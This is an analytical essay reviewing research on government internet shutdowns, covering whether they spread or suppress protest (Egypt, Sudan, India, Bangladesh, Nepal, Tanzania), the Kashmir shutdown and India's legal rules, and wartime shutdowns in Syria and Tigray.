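Hassanpour explains the spread with a threshold model, in which each person joins a protest once a large enough share of their contacts have joined. A few radicals will protest whatever others do. Suppose someone would go out if a quarter of their contacts did. With 40 contacts online, two of whom are protesting, the share is 5% and the person stays at home. If the network fails and leaves only four neighbours, including the same two protesters, the share is 50% and the person goes out. This raises the share for their other neighbours.

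The result depends on where the radicals are. If the two protesters had been distant friends and the four neighbours had all stayed at home, the shutdown would have lowered the share from 5% to zero. In the model, a shutdown could spread a protest, but it would have the opposite effect on people who know the movement only through their phones.

In an article for Le Monde diplomatique, Hassanpour (2012) describes the shutdown's effects on the street. People with no interest in politics went out to look for relatives they could not phone, and ended up in the crowd. News travelled face to face, and some people carried messages along Cairo's metro lines. Protesters met at nearby squares and mosques because they could not coordinate a march to Tahrir. The shutdown also kept the government's threats of retaliation from reaching people. When the connections came back, people again converged on Tahrir,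 which Hassanpour treats as further evidence that the networks had concentrated the protest.

Gerbaudo, in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'*, agrees that the shutdown brought people out, but describes them gathering in the city centre, whereas Hassanpour describes crowds forming in their own neighbourhoods. On Gerbaudo's account, the shutdown turned many middle-class young people against the regime, and those who had been following the protests online went to Tahrir in person when they lost access. Both accounts could be right about different people or different days, but a larger crowd in Tahrir would not be evidence for the threshold model.

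The timing seriously weakens both accounts. 28 January was a Friday, and organisers had called a "Friday of Anger" before the government cut the networks. Midday prayers bring many men to mosques all over Cairo, so marches that start after prayers start in many places at once. The Muslim Brotherhood, Egypt's largest opposition movement, had also told its members to join that day. Either the prayers or the Brotherhood's call could have produced protests in many places even with the internet running. People may also have returned to Tahrir because protesters held the square from that evening and everyone knew where to go.

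Egyptians still got some news during the shutdown. Almost every minute of the uprising was on television, according to MERIP's *Revolution and Counter-Revolution in the Egyptian Media* (2011), and Al Jazeera, the Qatari satellite channel, collected reports over landlines. The loss of mobile phones may have mattered more than the loss of the internet. Egypt had 23 million internet users in a population of 80 million, and a parent who could not reach a daughter by phone had a stronger reason to go out than one who could not open Facebook. The government cut both services, so it is impossible to separate their effects in this case.

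Hassanpour cites a parallel in Syria, where the internet went down for a day on 3 June 2011 and an Associated Press correspondent described the protests as apparently the biggest of the uprising. In *How censorship can backfire*, Keating mentions Iran in 1979, when the largest demonstrations of the revolution took place during an information blackout. These examples show that large protests can happen without modern communications. They provide little evidence of how often a shutdown makes a protest larger, because nobody selected them from a full list of shutdowns that included those that did not enlarge protests.

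### The selection problem

Governments cut access when they expect unrest, so protests and shutdowns will tend to occur together even if the shutdowns have no effect. Suppose a city has 10 protests today and would have 20 tomorrow without a shutdown. The government cuts the internet overnight, which prevents five of them, so 15 take place. Anyone who compares the two days will see a rise of 50% and conclude that the shutdown backfired, although it reduced protest by a quarter.

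The error can also make a shutdown that increases protests appear to reduce them. If the government waits until the peak, when there are 20 protests today and would otherwise be eight tomorrow, and the shutdown provokes four more, protests will still fall from 20 to 12. Officials will then credit the shutdown with calming the city.

Comparing places that lost the internet with places that kept it does not by itself isolate the effect of a shutdown, because officials choose where to impose one. Miner (2025) found in *Strategic disruptions* that the distribution of shutdowns within India fits a theory that governments target political opponents, and opposition areas may protest more for reasons unrelated to shutdowns. Researchers also take most of their protest counts from news reports, and a shutdown makes reporting harder, so a fall in recorded protests may partly reflect protests that went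 unreported.

A convincing study needs places that were equally likely to protest and equally likely to lose access, some of which kept it by accident.

### Evidence from Africa and India

Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020), in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, examined shutdowns in Africa between January 2017 and early May 2019. They compared daily counts of peaceful demonstrations and riots before, during and after each shutdown, using data from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. They focused on Algeria, Cameroon, Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Sudan, where people were already protesting when the shutdowns began.

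Rydzak and colleagues found no strong or immediately clear effect in either direction. When a sustained series of protests preceded a shutdown, the protests generally continued or spiked after it began. Ethiopia blocked social media in December 2017, and the days with the most simultaneous demonstrations were 29 November, before the block, and 19 December, in the middle of it. In Algeria, protests were at some of their most frequent during shutdowns in both 2017 and 2019. The study has no comparison group, and Rydzak and colleagues say they did not set out to establish statistical links. It can show that shutdowns often fail to end protests, but not whether the protests would have been larger without the shutdowns.

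The most detailed evidence comes from Sudan, where the government blocked social media for 68 days from December 2018, during an uprising against President Omar al-Bashir. Facebook's share of the country's social media page views fell from an average of 56% to below 10%, so the block changed what people did online. Yet protesters stayed off the streets on only 18 of the uprising's 113 days, and three of the four largest surges in protest took place during the block. The timing of those surges is weak evidence, though, because the block covered 60% of the uprising and two or three of the four would have fallen within it by chance.

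The location of protests in Sudan doesn't fit Hassanpour's result. Khartoum, the capital, had 11% of the country's protest events in December and 30.5% in March. Its share rose at the same pace with and without the block. Rydzak and colleagues point out that Hassanpour studied one city over a few days, and suggest that protests may concentrate again if a disruption lasts long enough for people to adapt. They also stress the role of the Sudanese Professionals Association, a group of 17 unions that could coordinate and discipline the movement without relying on Facebook. Rioting by citizens almost disappeared during the block, whereas Rydzak's earlier study of India, *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, found that people without internet access turned from peaceful to violent tactics.

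Two newer studies use India's many local shutdowns to better estimate whether shutdowns affect protests. Belenkov and Sedashov (2025), in *A cork or a faucet?*, used data on Indian districts from 2016 to 2022 to test whether a shutdown changed the expected number of protests in the same district the next day. In the models that gave a statistically significant result, the number rose. The shutdowns came before the protests, but the same pattern would appear if officials correctly foresaw protests and cut the internet the day before. Belenkov and Sedashov also had no attendance figures. If a shutdown replaced one march of 10,000 people with five gatherings of 500, it would count as an increase even though total attendance fell by three quarters.

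In the preliminary paper *Disconnecting Dissent*, Schiller (2024) takes the selection problem more seriously. Indian officials order shutdowns by district, but a few long-range phone masts send a signal across district borders. Schiller mapped these masts and found subdistricts under shutdown where at least half the area could still receive a signal from a neighbouring district. These subdistricts had the same unrest and the same shutdown order as those next to them, but kept some access by accident. The main comparison covers 102 subdistricts with a stray signal and 128 without, in the weeks before and after each shutdown. It excludes Jammu and Kashmir, where shutdowns are unusually long and complicated.

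Riots fell in both groups, by an average of 0.46 per subdistrict where a signal remained but by only about 0.2 where it did not. Schiller describes the difference, 0.25 riots, as an increase caused by the shutdown. The unrest was already subsiding, and it subsided more slowly without the internet. This would explain why officials believe that shutdowns work, because they see riots fall afterwards and have nothing to compare the fall with.

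Schiller found no detectable effect on peaceful protests, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall. There was limited evidence that unrest spread to more places, as riots reached more subdistricts after a shutdown but protests did not. Schiller thinks it more likely that disorganised crowds turned violent. Fewer than 0.5% of the protest descriptions mention the shutdown, so it was rarely the stated grievance.

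The design has weaknesses. It assumes that people in the border areas could use the signal shown on the map, and those areas were also more populous, with 636,000 people on average compared with 465,000. The riot result is also less certain when the calculation treats repeated observations of the same subdistrict as related. The study is still better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and it does not support the claim that shutdowns restore order within a week.

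### Bangladesh, Nepal and Tanzania

Three recent cases offer a less precise test of the Egyptian finding. In July 2024, students in Bangladesh were protesting against a quota that reserved 30% of government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 independence war. After police and government supporters killed several protesters, the authorities cut mobile data and then, on the evening of 18 July, almost all internet access. A day later, they imposed a curfew and sent in the army. Fixed-line internet began to return on 23 July and mobile data on 28 July.

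The streets grew quieter in the second half of the shutdown, but by then the Supreme Court had cut the veterans' quota to 5% and soldiers were patrolling the cities. Within days, protesters returned in larger numbers, now demanding that Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resign. Another mobile internet cut on 4 August did not prevent a mass march on the capital, and Hasina fled the country the next day.

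*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) points to the killings as a cause of the escalation. It uses a statistical model to compare the country's administrative divisions over time, and finds that deaths in a division were followed by more protest there the next day. The model removes anything that affected the whole country on the same day, including the national shutdown, so it cannot show whether the shutdown increased or reduced protest. The paper calls its result clear causal evidence, but police may also kill more people where a protest is already accelerating. Deaths are still a plausible reason for the larger protests of August, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute their effect to the shutdown.

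In Nepal the block came before the mass protests and helped to start them. Young people were already angry about corruption and had been sharing videos of the luxurious lives of politicians' children. The ban of 4 September 2025 took away most of their platforms, which gave them a new grievance that affected almost everyone with a phone. But they could still organise because the internet itself stayed on. TikTok had registered with the government and remained available, and protesters used VPNs to reach Discord, a banned group chat service.

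Police killed 19 people at the first large demonstrations on 8 September, and the government lifted the ban that night. The most destructive unrest came the next day, when crowds burned the parliament building and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The platforms were back by then, so the deaths did more to cause the final escalation than missing news or broken connections did. Nepal's case supports the view that a block can provoke people, but it does not test Hassanpour's theory, which concerns people who have lost contact with each other.

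Tanzania is the clearest case of a government staying in power after shutting down the internet. The main opposition candidates were in jail or off the ballot when the country voted on 29 October 2025. Protests broke out in Dar es Salaam and other cities, and the authorities cut the internet the same day. Police imposed a curfew in Dar es Salaam, and security forces fired on protesters. Hundreds of people died, according to later opposition and UN accounts. The electoral commission gave President Samia Suluhu Hassan about 98% of the vote, and connections returned on 3 November, the day of her inauguration.

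The protests had subsided by then, but a curfew and live ammunition could have ended them even with the internet on. Egypt's police also used force in 2011, but its soldiers stood aside, while Tanzania's helped the government regain control of the streets. That is a more obvious difference between the two countries than anything about their networks.

### What a government can gain

A government may consider a shutdown successful even if the number of protests does not fall, because it may want only to get through a few days, such as those between a vote and an inauguration. Good Authority's *In dozens of countries, governments rely on internet shutdowns to hide repression* explains that protesters lose their messaging apps, alert systems and crowdsourced protest maps. Movements that have grown quickly online suffer most because their members have seldom met and, unlike Sudan's unions, may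 have no other way to reach each other.

How much a government gains by disrupting coordination depends on timing. Protesters need the network mainly to agree on a time and place, and once they have agreed, a shutdown comes too late to stop that gathering. They need no messages to meet at a regular time and place, such as the main square after Friday prayers. A shutdown before the first gathering could do more, and could give the police time to occupy a square or arrest organisers before the rest of the movement finds out what has happened. But officials would then have to disconnect people based on a forecast of protest.

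Shutdowns also help governments keep images from the outside world, a benefit that counts of protests do not measure. Rydzak and colleagues describe shutdowns as "invisibility cloaks" for abuses by security forces. Mubarak gained little from this because foreign television crews were already in Cairo. Tanzania's government gained more because much of the footage of the killings appeared only after the internet came back, when Hassan had already taken office. The police then warned people against sharing it. Late footage still has some effect. *Internet blackouts and digital authoritarianism* describes a movement whose coordination stalled during a shutdown but which later regrouped with the help of delayed uploads and archives kept by supporters abroad.

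These advantages are largest for a government whose security forces will obey it and which can keep the network down as long as necessary. Iran has suppressed several waves of protest under these conditions. Egypt's government met neither condition for long, because the army would not clear the streets and each day offline cost money and drew more foreign pressure.

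## India and Kashmir: regional shutdowns against rumour and riot

Indian officials usually cut mobile data in one district, or a few neighbouring ones, for a few days. They have never disconnected the whole country, as Egypt did. A mobile cut still affects almost everyone in the area, because few people have a wired connection. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023), a statistics paper that applies its method to Indian shutdowns, notes that only 3.74% of the country's internet subscribers had one in 2022. The paper counts at least 646 shutdowns between 2018 and 2023. Many were meant to stop a rumour from reaching a crowd online before the police could deny it. The longest was in Kashmir, where normal mobile speeds took 18 months to return.

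### The officials' argument

State governments order more than 90% of shutdowns in India, according to Schiller, but only a minority of these cover a whole state. The argument for local shutdowns is that a video can pass through hundreds of group chats before police reach the first affected village. In 2018, mobs in several states killed people who had been falsely accused on WhatsApp of kidnapping children. Officials therefore sometimes cut access before any violence occurs, to keep footage of religious attacks or police brutality from spreading.

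The state of Bihar described its shutdown procedure in evidence for *Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and Its Impact* (2021), a report to India's parliament by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. Officials may request a shutdown over rumours that have disturbed the peace or could do so, but only when they must stop "undesirable messages" and have no other way to do it. District officials have to set out their reasons, what might happen if the state does nothing, and how long the shutdown should last.

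Bihar's representative accepted a trade-off between public order and personal liberty, and said the state minimised the inconvenience by limiting how long shutdowns lasted and the area they covered. Bihar had suspended internet services three times since September 2018, each time for four or five days and within a single district.

The central government made a broader case when it defended the Kashmir shutdown before the Supreme Court. The judgment, by Ramana (2020), in *Anuradha Bhasin versus Union of India*, records the argument of Solicitor General Tushar Mehta:

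- The state's first duty is to protect life and property, and Kashmir had long suffered from cross-border terrorism, both physical and digital.
- Social media lets one person reach many others at once, so people outside India could use it to incite violence with targeted messages, false news and fake images.
- Newspapers communicate in one direction, whereas internet users can reply and pass messages on, so the case law on press freedom should not apply to the internet.
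- The dark web, a hidden part of the internet, lets people buy weapons.
- Officials cannot separate troublemakers from ordinary citizens, and an attempt in 2017 to block only some websites had failed.
- Officers on the ground know the threat best, so judges should not substitute their own opinion.

In 2019, HuffPost India quoted foreign minister S. Jaishankar asking how he could cut off terrorists from their masters "but keep the internet open for other people."

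Schiller cites studies in which social media increased hate crimes, both by exposing people to hateful content and by making attacks easier to organise, which gives the argument about incitement some support. It is less clear that a shutdown is the right remedy. India's telecoms department told the parliamentary committee that phone calls and text messages normally keep working during a data cut, so a rumour can still spread, although more slowly and without video. The police also lose their quickest way to deny it. In *Digital Barricades and Blackouts*, a study of shutdowns during India's farmers' protests, Madapathi (2024) argues that many of them increased the spread of misinformation.

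Narrower measures also exist. After the killings of 2018, WhatsApp stopped its Indian users from forwarding a message to more than five chats at a time, which slows every rumour a little without restricting the rest of the internet. In court, Kapil Sibal, a lawyer for one of the petitioners, pointed out that the authorities in Bihar and in Jammu and Kashmir had blocked only social media in 2017 and could have done so again. Mehta replied that the 2017 attempt had failed. This is plausible, since people can use VPNs to get around such blocks, but it does not explain why the government also had to cut landlines.

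### Kashmir, August 2019 to February 2021

Kashmir is a mostly Muslim valley that both India and Pakistan claim, and militants there have fought Indian rule since 1989. The valley was part of the state of Jammu and Kashmir, which had special autonomy under Article 370 of the Indian constitution until the government revoked it on 5 August 2019. The day before, the government cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet throughout the valley, home to about seven million people. It also sent in thousands of extra troops, restricted movement, closed schools and offices, and told tourists to cut short their stay. The security forces detained thousands of people, and most political leaders were soon under house arrest.

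Services returned in stages:

| Date | What came back |
|---|---|
| August and September 2019 | Landlines, area by area |
| 14 October 2019 | Calls on mobile phones with a monthly contract |
| January 2020 | Text messages, broadband for hospitals, and 2G mobile data for a whitelist of 153 sites, soon extended to 301 |
| 4 March 2020 | The rest of the web, including social media, still at 2G speeds on phones |
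| 16 August 2020 | 4G in two of the territory's 20 districts |
| 5 February 2021 | 4G everywhere |

The whitelist covered banks, government services, universities and some news sites, but no social media. Officials had to think of every site that people might legitimately need. Approved pages often failed to load properly because websites fetch images and software from many other addresses, which were not on the list. Many Kashmiris used VPNs to get round the restrictions.

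The harm to healthcare was most visible in the first weeks, when families could not phone for an ambulance. Poor patients had trouble using a public insurance scheme because hospitals checked their entitlement online. On 16 September 2019 the Supreme Court told the state to restore normal life and, subject to national security, to reconnect communications, particularly for healthcare. Hospitals did not get broadband back until more than three months later.

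Slow mobile data became a medical problem during the pandemic. In March 2020 a surgeon in Srinagar, Kashmir's largest city, complained of spending an hour trying to download a 24-megabyte guide to intensive care. That is about what one would expect from 2G, since the file takes 64 minutes at 50 kilobits per second.

Schools were already closed when the shutdown began. Mehta told the court that they had since reopened, but the pandemic closed them again in March 2020. Teachers elsewhere in India moved to video lessons, which a 2G connection cannot carry, so pupils in Kashmir without fixed broadband had only recordings or text, or no lessons at all. The harm to education grew in the second half of the restrictions, when mobile internet had been restored but only at 2G speed.

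Businesses lost orders, payments and contact with customers outside the valley. The Kashmir Times, whose executive editor Anuradha Bhasin brought the court case, could not publish its Srinagar edition. Some people who had the time and could afford the fare took the train to Banihal, a town beyond the valley, to file tax returns or apply for exams at internet cafés.

The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industry estimated that the valley lost 178.8 billion rupees, or about $2.5 billion, in the 120 days to 3 December 2019. It started from the state's official output for 2017–18, counted only the valley's ten districts, which have about 55% of the state's population, and estimated losses in farming, industry and services. It also estimated that almost half a million people had lost their jobs.

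This figure covers all the economic losses of those months, though it is often presented as the cost of the internet shutdown alone. Even with the network running, the restrictions on movement would have emptied shops, and the order for tourists to leave would have emptied hotels. The chamber also represents businesses that wanted the restrictions lifted. Its estimate is useful as a measure of the whole lockdown, but nobody has reliably separated out the internet shutdown's share.

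### Did shutdowns reduce violence?

Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* was the first independent attempt to measure how shutdowns affect the form of protest. Rydzak matched shutdowns in Indian states in 2016 with records of collective action, and used statistical models to compare unrest with and without a shutdown. The main analysis did not cover Jammu and Kashmir. Shutdowns were associated with a much larger increase in violent action than in peaceful protest. Rydzak told HuffPost India that violence was roughly four times its normal level after a shutdown, but that the exact increase was hard to state with certainty.

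Rydzak's explanation is that a peaceful march takes more coordination than a riot, which needs only angry people who are already near one another. Organisers of a march must set a time and route and find people to keep order, and they do much of this online. If a shutdown makes the march harder to arrange but people are still angry, some may turn to violence.

Rydzak found that shutdowns had only weak effects on both organised and leaderless protests, which fits this explanation poorly. If coordination were decisive, organised protests should suffer much more. Rydzak also found that peaceful action became more common when security forces used violence during a shutdown, possibly because more people then had a reason to protest.

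Officials cut access where they already expect violence, so the fourfold difference is not an estimate of the effect of shutdowns. Schiller points out that research of this kind, including Rydzak's, does little to correct for this beyond controlling for earlier unrest. The comparison also uses whole states, so a riot in one of Uttar Pradesh's 75 districts could count as happening during a shutdown in another district several hundred kilometres away.

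A later study found a small effect in the opposite direction. The Global Information and Technology Controls Hub's *A Bayesian Analysis of Collective Action and Internet Shutdowns in India* (2022) summarises work by Michael Collyer and Joss Wright, who combined Access Now's list of shutdowns with daily counts of protests and riots from 2016 to 2019. Across India, riots made a shutdown more likely on the same day. The number of riots then fell by 0.08 with each further day of a shutdown, while the number of protests showed no clear change. In Jammu and Kashmir, neither number changed as a shutdown went on.

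The fall in riots is weak evidence that shutdowns work. Riots usually die down after a few days anyway, and the fall comes from comparing early days of a shutdown with later ones, without comparable places that stayed online. Schiller's study, which did include such places, suggests a modest increase in riots. No study of India so far gives good evidence that shutdowns reduce violence.

Those results provide little evidence about Kashmir, which Schiller left out and where people have had years to learn to organise offline. The evidence on 2019 is mostly descriptive. Rydzak told HuffPost India that protests and riots continued at about their earlier pace and grew for four days after the blackout began. Thousands of people gathered in Soura, a neighbourhood of Srinagar, and clashed with security forces while all phone service was cut off.

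The government's best evidence for the shutdown was the death toll. Home minister Amit Shah told parliament in November 2019 that police fire had killed nobody since 5 August. In 2016, dozens of civilians had died in the unrest after security forces killed Burhan Wani, a popular young militant. But the authorities had also restricted communications in 2016. In 2019 the blackout was more complete, the government made mass arrests, and it had sent large numbers of troops into the valley before the announcement. Any of these could account for fewer deaths.

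The argument that shutdowns prevent terrorist attacks is harder to test, because prevented attacks can't be counted. Small armed groups have a strong reason to prepare for a shutdown, and Rydzak notes that they can use walkie-talkies or mesh networks, in which nearby devices pass messages directly to each other. Ordinary residents seldom have such equipment ready, so a shutdown may hinder them more than the militants.

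Officials may also consider more than public safety when deciding where to cut internet access. Miner found that Indian shutdowns mostly occurred in areas where the ruling party had less support, after violence by its opponents and before an escalation in military violence. Shutdowns may precede military violence because the army wants communications down for tactical reasons before an operation, or because the government wants fewer witnesses.

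### The law and its limits

The power to suspend communications comes from the Telegraph Act of 1885, which lets the central or a state government stop messages during a "public emergency" or in the interest of public safety. The Act defines neither term. Before 2017, officials relied on section 144 of the criminal procedure code, under which a local magistrate can issue orders to prevent a disturbance. The government then issued the Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services Rules, which set out a procedure:

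1. The home secretary of the state or of the central government issues a written order with reasons.
2. In an emergency, a less senior official of at least joint secretary rank may issue it instead, but it lapses if the home secretary does not confirm it within 24 hours.
3. A police officer of at least superintendent rank delivers the order to the phone companies.
4. A review committee of three senior officials meets within five days and records whether the order complied with the Act.

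In Bhasin's case, the government refused to give the petitioners its orders, although it said it could show them to the court. It claimed a legal privilege to withhold them, dropped the claim, and then produced only samples, saying the orders were numerous and changed daily. Ramana rejected that excuse because people cannot challenge an order they have not seen. The judgment quotes the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's remark that there is no greater legal monstrosity than "a secret statute".

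The court ruled on 10 January 2020, more than five months after the cut began. It held that the constitution protects free speech and trade conducted over the internet, but took no position on whether access itself is a right, because no lawyer had argued that it was. It also accepted that a restriction may amount to a complete ban in some circumstances. It required governments to publish every suspension order, keep it proportionate and temporary, and have the review committee reassess it at least every seven working days. Where the internet was likely to stay off, officials had to consider allowing hospital services, government websites and limited online banking.

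The judgment required the authorities to review the orders, but it did not restore Kashmir's internet or declare the shutdown unlawful. The whitelist followed within days. In May 2020 the Supreme Court declined to restore 4G itself and left the decision to a special committee headed by the central home secretary, whose ministry was a party to the dispute. In November 2020 the government amended the rules to limit each order to 15 days, but officials can issue a new order when one expires, and in Kashmir they kept renewing the 2G restriction.

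Compliance since the ruling has been uneven. Jammu and Kashmir told the parliamentary committee that it had published online all 93 orders it had issued since the judgment. Seventy-six of them confirmed directions that less senior officers had already given, which means the emergency procedure had become the usual one. Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, reported in 2023 that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet at least once between 2020 and 2022, and that 11 of these had not published their orders as the court required.

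There is even less evidence that the reviews restrain anyone. The telecoms department told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that it did not know how many orders the review committees had overturned, or whether every state had set up a committee; Delhi had not. When the Standing Committee asked why the review committees had no retired judge or member of the public, officials replied that a state's law secretary is usually a serving judge. The law secretary brings some legal knowledge, but sits with two other senior officials of the government that issued the order.

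Neither the telecoms department nor the home ministry kept a national record of shutdowns. The home ministry explained that the national crime bureau counts riots because they are crimes, and suspending the internet is not a crime. The central government therefore could not compare riots in places with and without a shutdown, although it already collected the riot figures. The parliamentary committee concluded that officials had "grossly misused" the rules, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. Business Standard's *Parl panel pulls up DoT on internet shutdowns* reports that the committee complained in 2023 that shutdowns continued without any empirical study of their effects and that the telecoms department had not acted on several of its recommendations.

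In November 2024, India replaced its 2017 shutdown rules with new ones under a telecommunications act that parliament passed in 2023. The rules themselves now require shutdown orders to be published. Each order must state its reasons, a defined area and a duration of no more than 15 days. The review committees still consist of three government officials.

### Why the count fell in 2025

Access Now recorded 65 shutdowns in India in 2025, across 12 states and territories. It had recorded 84 in 2022, 116 in 2023 and 84 in 2024. The 2025 total was the lowest since 2017, and Rosson and Anthonio do not explain the fall.

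India had 32 fewer shutdowns in 2024 than in 2023, and most of the drop came from Manipur, a north-eastern state where ethnic violence broke out in May 2023. Access Now counted 47 shutdowns there in 2023 and 21 in 2024. The 2024 rules may make officials hesitate to order a shutdown on weak grounds, because they must publish their reasons, but the rules came into force only at the end of that year, too late to explain the drop. A single local conflict can therefore change the national total more than a change in the law, and the further fall in 2025 may also be due more to events than to official restraint.

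Officials may also be turning to measures that shutdown trackers miss or count differently. At the end of December 2025, authorities in Jammu and Kashmir banned unauthorised VPNs for two months, and police reportedly penalised around 800 users, in some cases after searching their phones. Tech Policy Press described mobile suspensions and signal jammers around protest sites in Delhi in 2026. A jammer that covers only a few streets may never appear in a national count of shutdowns, even if it disrupts a protest as much as a district-wide shutdown would.

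Public opinion gives officials little reason to stop shutting down the internet. *Personal Experience and Public Support for Internet Shutdowns in Rural India* (Garimella, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Collis) tested whether experiencing a shutdown turns people against them. Participants who spent 48 hours offline became slightly more supportive of shutdowns. Two days may be too short to lose a job or miss a term of school, so we can't infer from this result what Kashmiris thought after 18 months.

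## Syria, Tigray and Myanmar: shutdowns in war

In a civil war, a government usually cuts communications to keep armed opponents from coordinating. Even a short shutdown can help, since a few hours of confusion among enemy units may be enough for government forces to take a town. Shutdowns also cut off civilians, who need phones and the internet to get paid, find food and learn where the fighting is. Civilians in Ethiopia's Tigray region and parts of Myanmar went without them for about two years.

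### The military reason for a shutdown

Syria's uprising against President Bashar al-Assad began in 2011 and grew into a civil war in which the rebels relied heavily on their phones. They talked over Skype and advised government soldiers on how to defect. In an article for Good Authority, the political scientist Anita Gohdes writes that they also used location services to find military targets and calibrate their weapons. A shutdown stops all of these uses at once, and it should do the most damage just before an attack, when commanders have no time to arrange another way to communicate.

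An army may also cut communications to stop residents from reporting where its soldiers are. Myanmar's military once cut phone service to eight townships in the Sagaing region from 7 am to 1 pm, which left more than a million people without a signal. Sources in the country told Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that the aim was to hide troop movements.

Armed groups have cut networks too. In August 2013 the Islamic State group captured a Syrian telecoms engineer, who told his interrogators how to disconnect the government-held parts of the north, including the city of Aleppo. In *Keeping Syria connected during war*, Madory (2025) recounts how fighters then pulled the fibre-optic cards out of routers in the town of Saraqib, which cut off much of the north until October. In 2015 rebels demanded a ransom to leave telecoms equipment in the city of Idlib intact. When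 the government refused, the rebels blew up the equipment, and Aleppo had no internet for about eight months.

### Killings during Syria's outages

*Pulling the plug* (Gohdes, 2015) tests whether Syria's government timed its shutdowns to support offensives. It compares the number of people the government killed on days with and without a nationwide outage between March 2011 and September 2013. Gohdes was a consultant for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which identified 191,369 deaths in the war up to April 2014.

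Killings rose before the internet went down. If the government normally killed 100 people a day, Gohdes's model would predict about 126 on the day before an outage and 109 a day during it. Kelberg's *War in the age of the smartphone* puts the predicted increase for the whole window around an outage at almost 47%. The rise was steepest where government forces were directly fighting armed opponents.

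Counts of deaths, like counts of protests, can miss more cases when the internet is down. Gohdes therefore used multiple systems estimation, which estimates the number of unrecorded deaths from the overlap between separate lists of victims. Suppose one group has recorded 100 deaths and another 80, and 40 names appear on both lists. The first group has recorded half of the victims on the second group's list, so it has probably recorded about half of all victims. The true total would then be about 200. The two lists contain 140 different names, so about 60 deaths are missing from both.

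The method assumes that a death on one list is no more likely than any other death to be on the second, although researchers with three or more lists can partly correct for links between the lists. It also can't detect deaths that no group had any chance of recording.

Gohdes found no systematic change during outages in the share of deaths that went undocumented, and concludes that the government either was not using the outages to hide massacres or tried to and failed. Activists could still add a death to their lists once the connection came back, so the result is evidence only against lasting concealment. A government might still gain from a delay of a few days, as Tanzania's did in 2025.

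Gohdes thinks the shutdowns accompanied offensives. Gohdes told the EFF, an American digital rights group, that every blackout was part of a larger campaign of repression, but that many offensives took place without a blackout. To test for coincidence, Gohdes moved the date of each outage by up to 30 days in either direction. Killings did not rise comparably around the false dates, so coincidence is unlikely. If the shutdowns had provoked protests that the government then suppressed, killings might have risen after the outages, but they did not.

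These tests do not establish the cause. A shutdown cannot have caused deaths the day before it began, and Gohdes does not argue that the shutdowns directly caused the increase. The most natural explanation is that one decision to attack led to both the killings and the shutdown. But heavy fighting can also break a network without a government order, which would produce the same pattern.

The outage of 29 November 2012 may have been such a case. It disconnected the whole country for several days, and there are at least three accounts of it:

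- The government blamed "terrorists", its word for the rebels, for cutting a cable in Damascus.
- Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, said an officer had told him that US government hackers had disabled a central router by accident while trying to install spying software.
- The engineer whom Islamic State later captured told Madory that a link lost power on the country's last working international route, a 400-kilometre line from Damascus to the coast.

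Hassanpour (2017), in *Civil War and Contagion in Small Worlds*, saw Snowden's story as the basis for a natural experiment, because an accident by foreign hackers would be unrelated to the Syrian army's plans. A company that monitored Syria's networks had also reported that the central routers were off but the physical lines had not failed. The engineer's account is at least as plausible, since he worked on the outage himself and Snowden's story is second-hand. If a power cut caused the outage, as the engineer said, the experiment fails, because power cuts were becoming more common as the fighting spread.

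Gohdes's result held when she left that outage out. But in a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief she reports only seven nationwide shutdowns between 2011 and 2014, so a mistake about the cause of one or two others could affect the result. There is better evidence that the June 2011 shutdown was ordered, since 40 of Syria's 59 networks disappeared within half an hour while those of the government and important industries stayed up.

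It is also unclear whether the rebels lost the ability to coordinate. Kelberg takes the higher death counts as a sign that the shutdowns worked for the government, at least in the short term. But the counts measure how many people the army killed, which could rise because it attacked with more troops and artillery. A direct test would compare how quickly rebel units responded to similar attacks with and without the internet. Short shutdowns would at least have left the rebels little time to adapt.

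A shutdown could also deprive the army of intelligence from online surveillance. *Information Control & State Repression* (Gohdes, 2014) used software to sort about 60,000 records into targeted killings, such as executions after arrest, and untargeted ones, such as deaths from shelling. About one killing in four was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none. Gohdes suggests that surveillance helped the government find particular opponents, and that it used more indiscriminate violence where it lacked that information. However, territorial control could explain much of the difference, because a government can arrest people in cities it holds but relies on shelling in cities it has lost.

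### Tigray: the blackout and the siege

War broke out in northern Ethiopia in early November 2020 between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party that ran the Tigray region, home to roughly six million people. Eritrea fought on the government's side. *The Communication Blockade during the Tigray Siege* (Gebreslassie, Kidanu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the federal government cut the region's internet, landlines and mobile phones at the start of the war. Some phone, banking and transport services returned after about two months. Tigrayan forces recaptured the regional capital, Mekelle, in June 2021, and the government then besieged the region until a truce in November 2022.

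The government disputed that it was responsible for the blackout. Ethio Telecom, the national phone company, released footage of armed people forcing their way into its compound in Mekelle, and officials accused the rebels of damaging the network. The network was damaged, and the Internet Society reports that by January 2023 the company had repaired 981 of 1,800 kilometres of broken fibre. But restoring service was also a political decision. The truce required the government to reconnect Tigray, yet weeks later the responsible minister, Belete Molla, said "There is no timeline", as Africanews reported in *Ethiopia offers no date for end to blackout in Tigray region* (2022).

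Fewer than one in five Ethiopians used the internet, according to a figure cited in flyingpenguin's *Ethiopia Shutoff Internet Almost Two Years Ago*, so the loss of phones and banks probably did more harm than the loss of websites. Banks closed because branches need a connection to check balances and record payments. Employers then could not pay wages into accounts, and people could not withdraw their savings. Humanitarian Outcomes (2021), a research group, found that people also struggled to contact relatives elsewhere to ask for money. Families could therefore go hungry even if they had savings, a job or relatives abroad.

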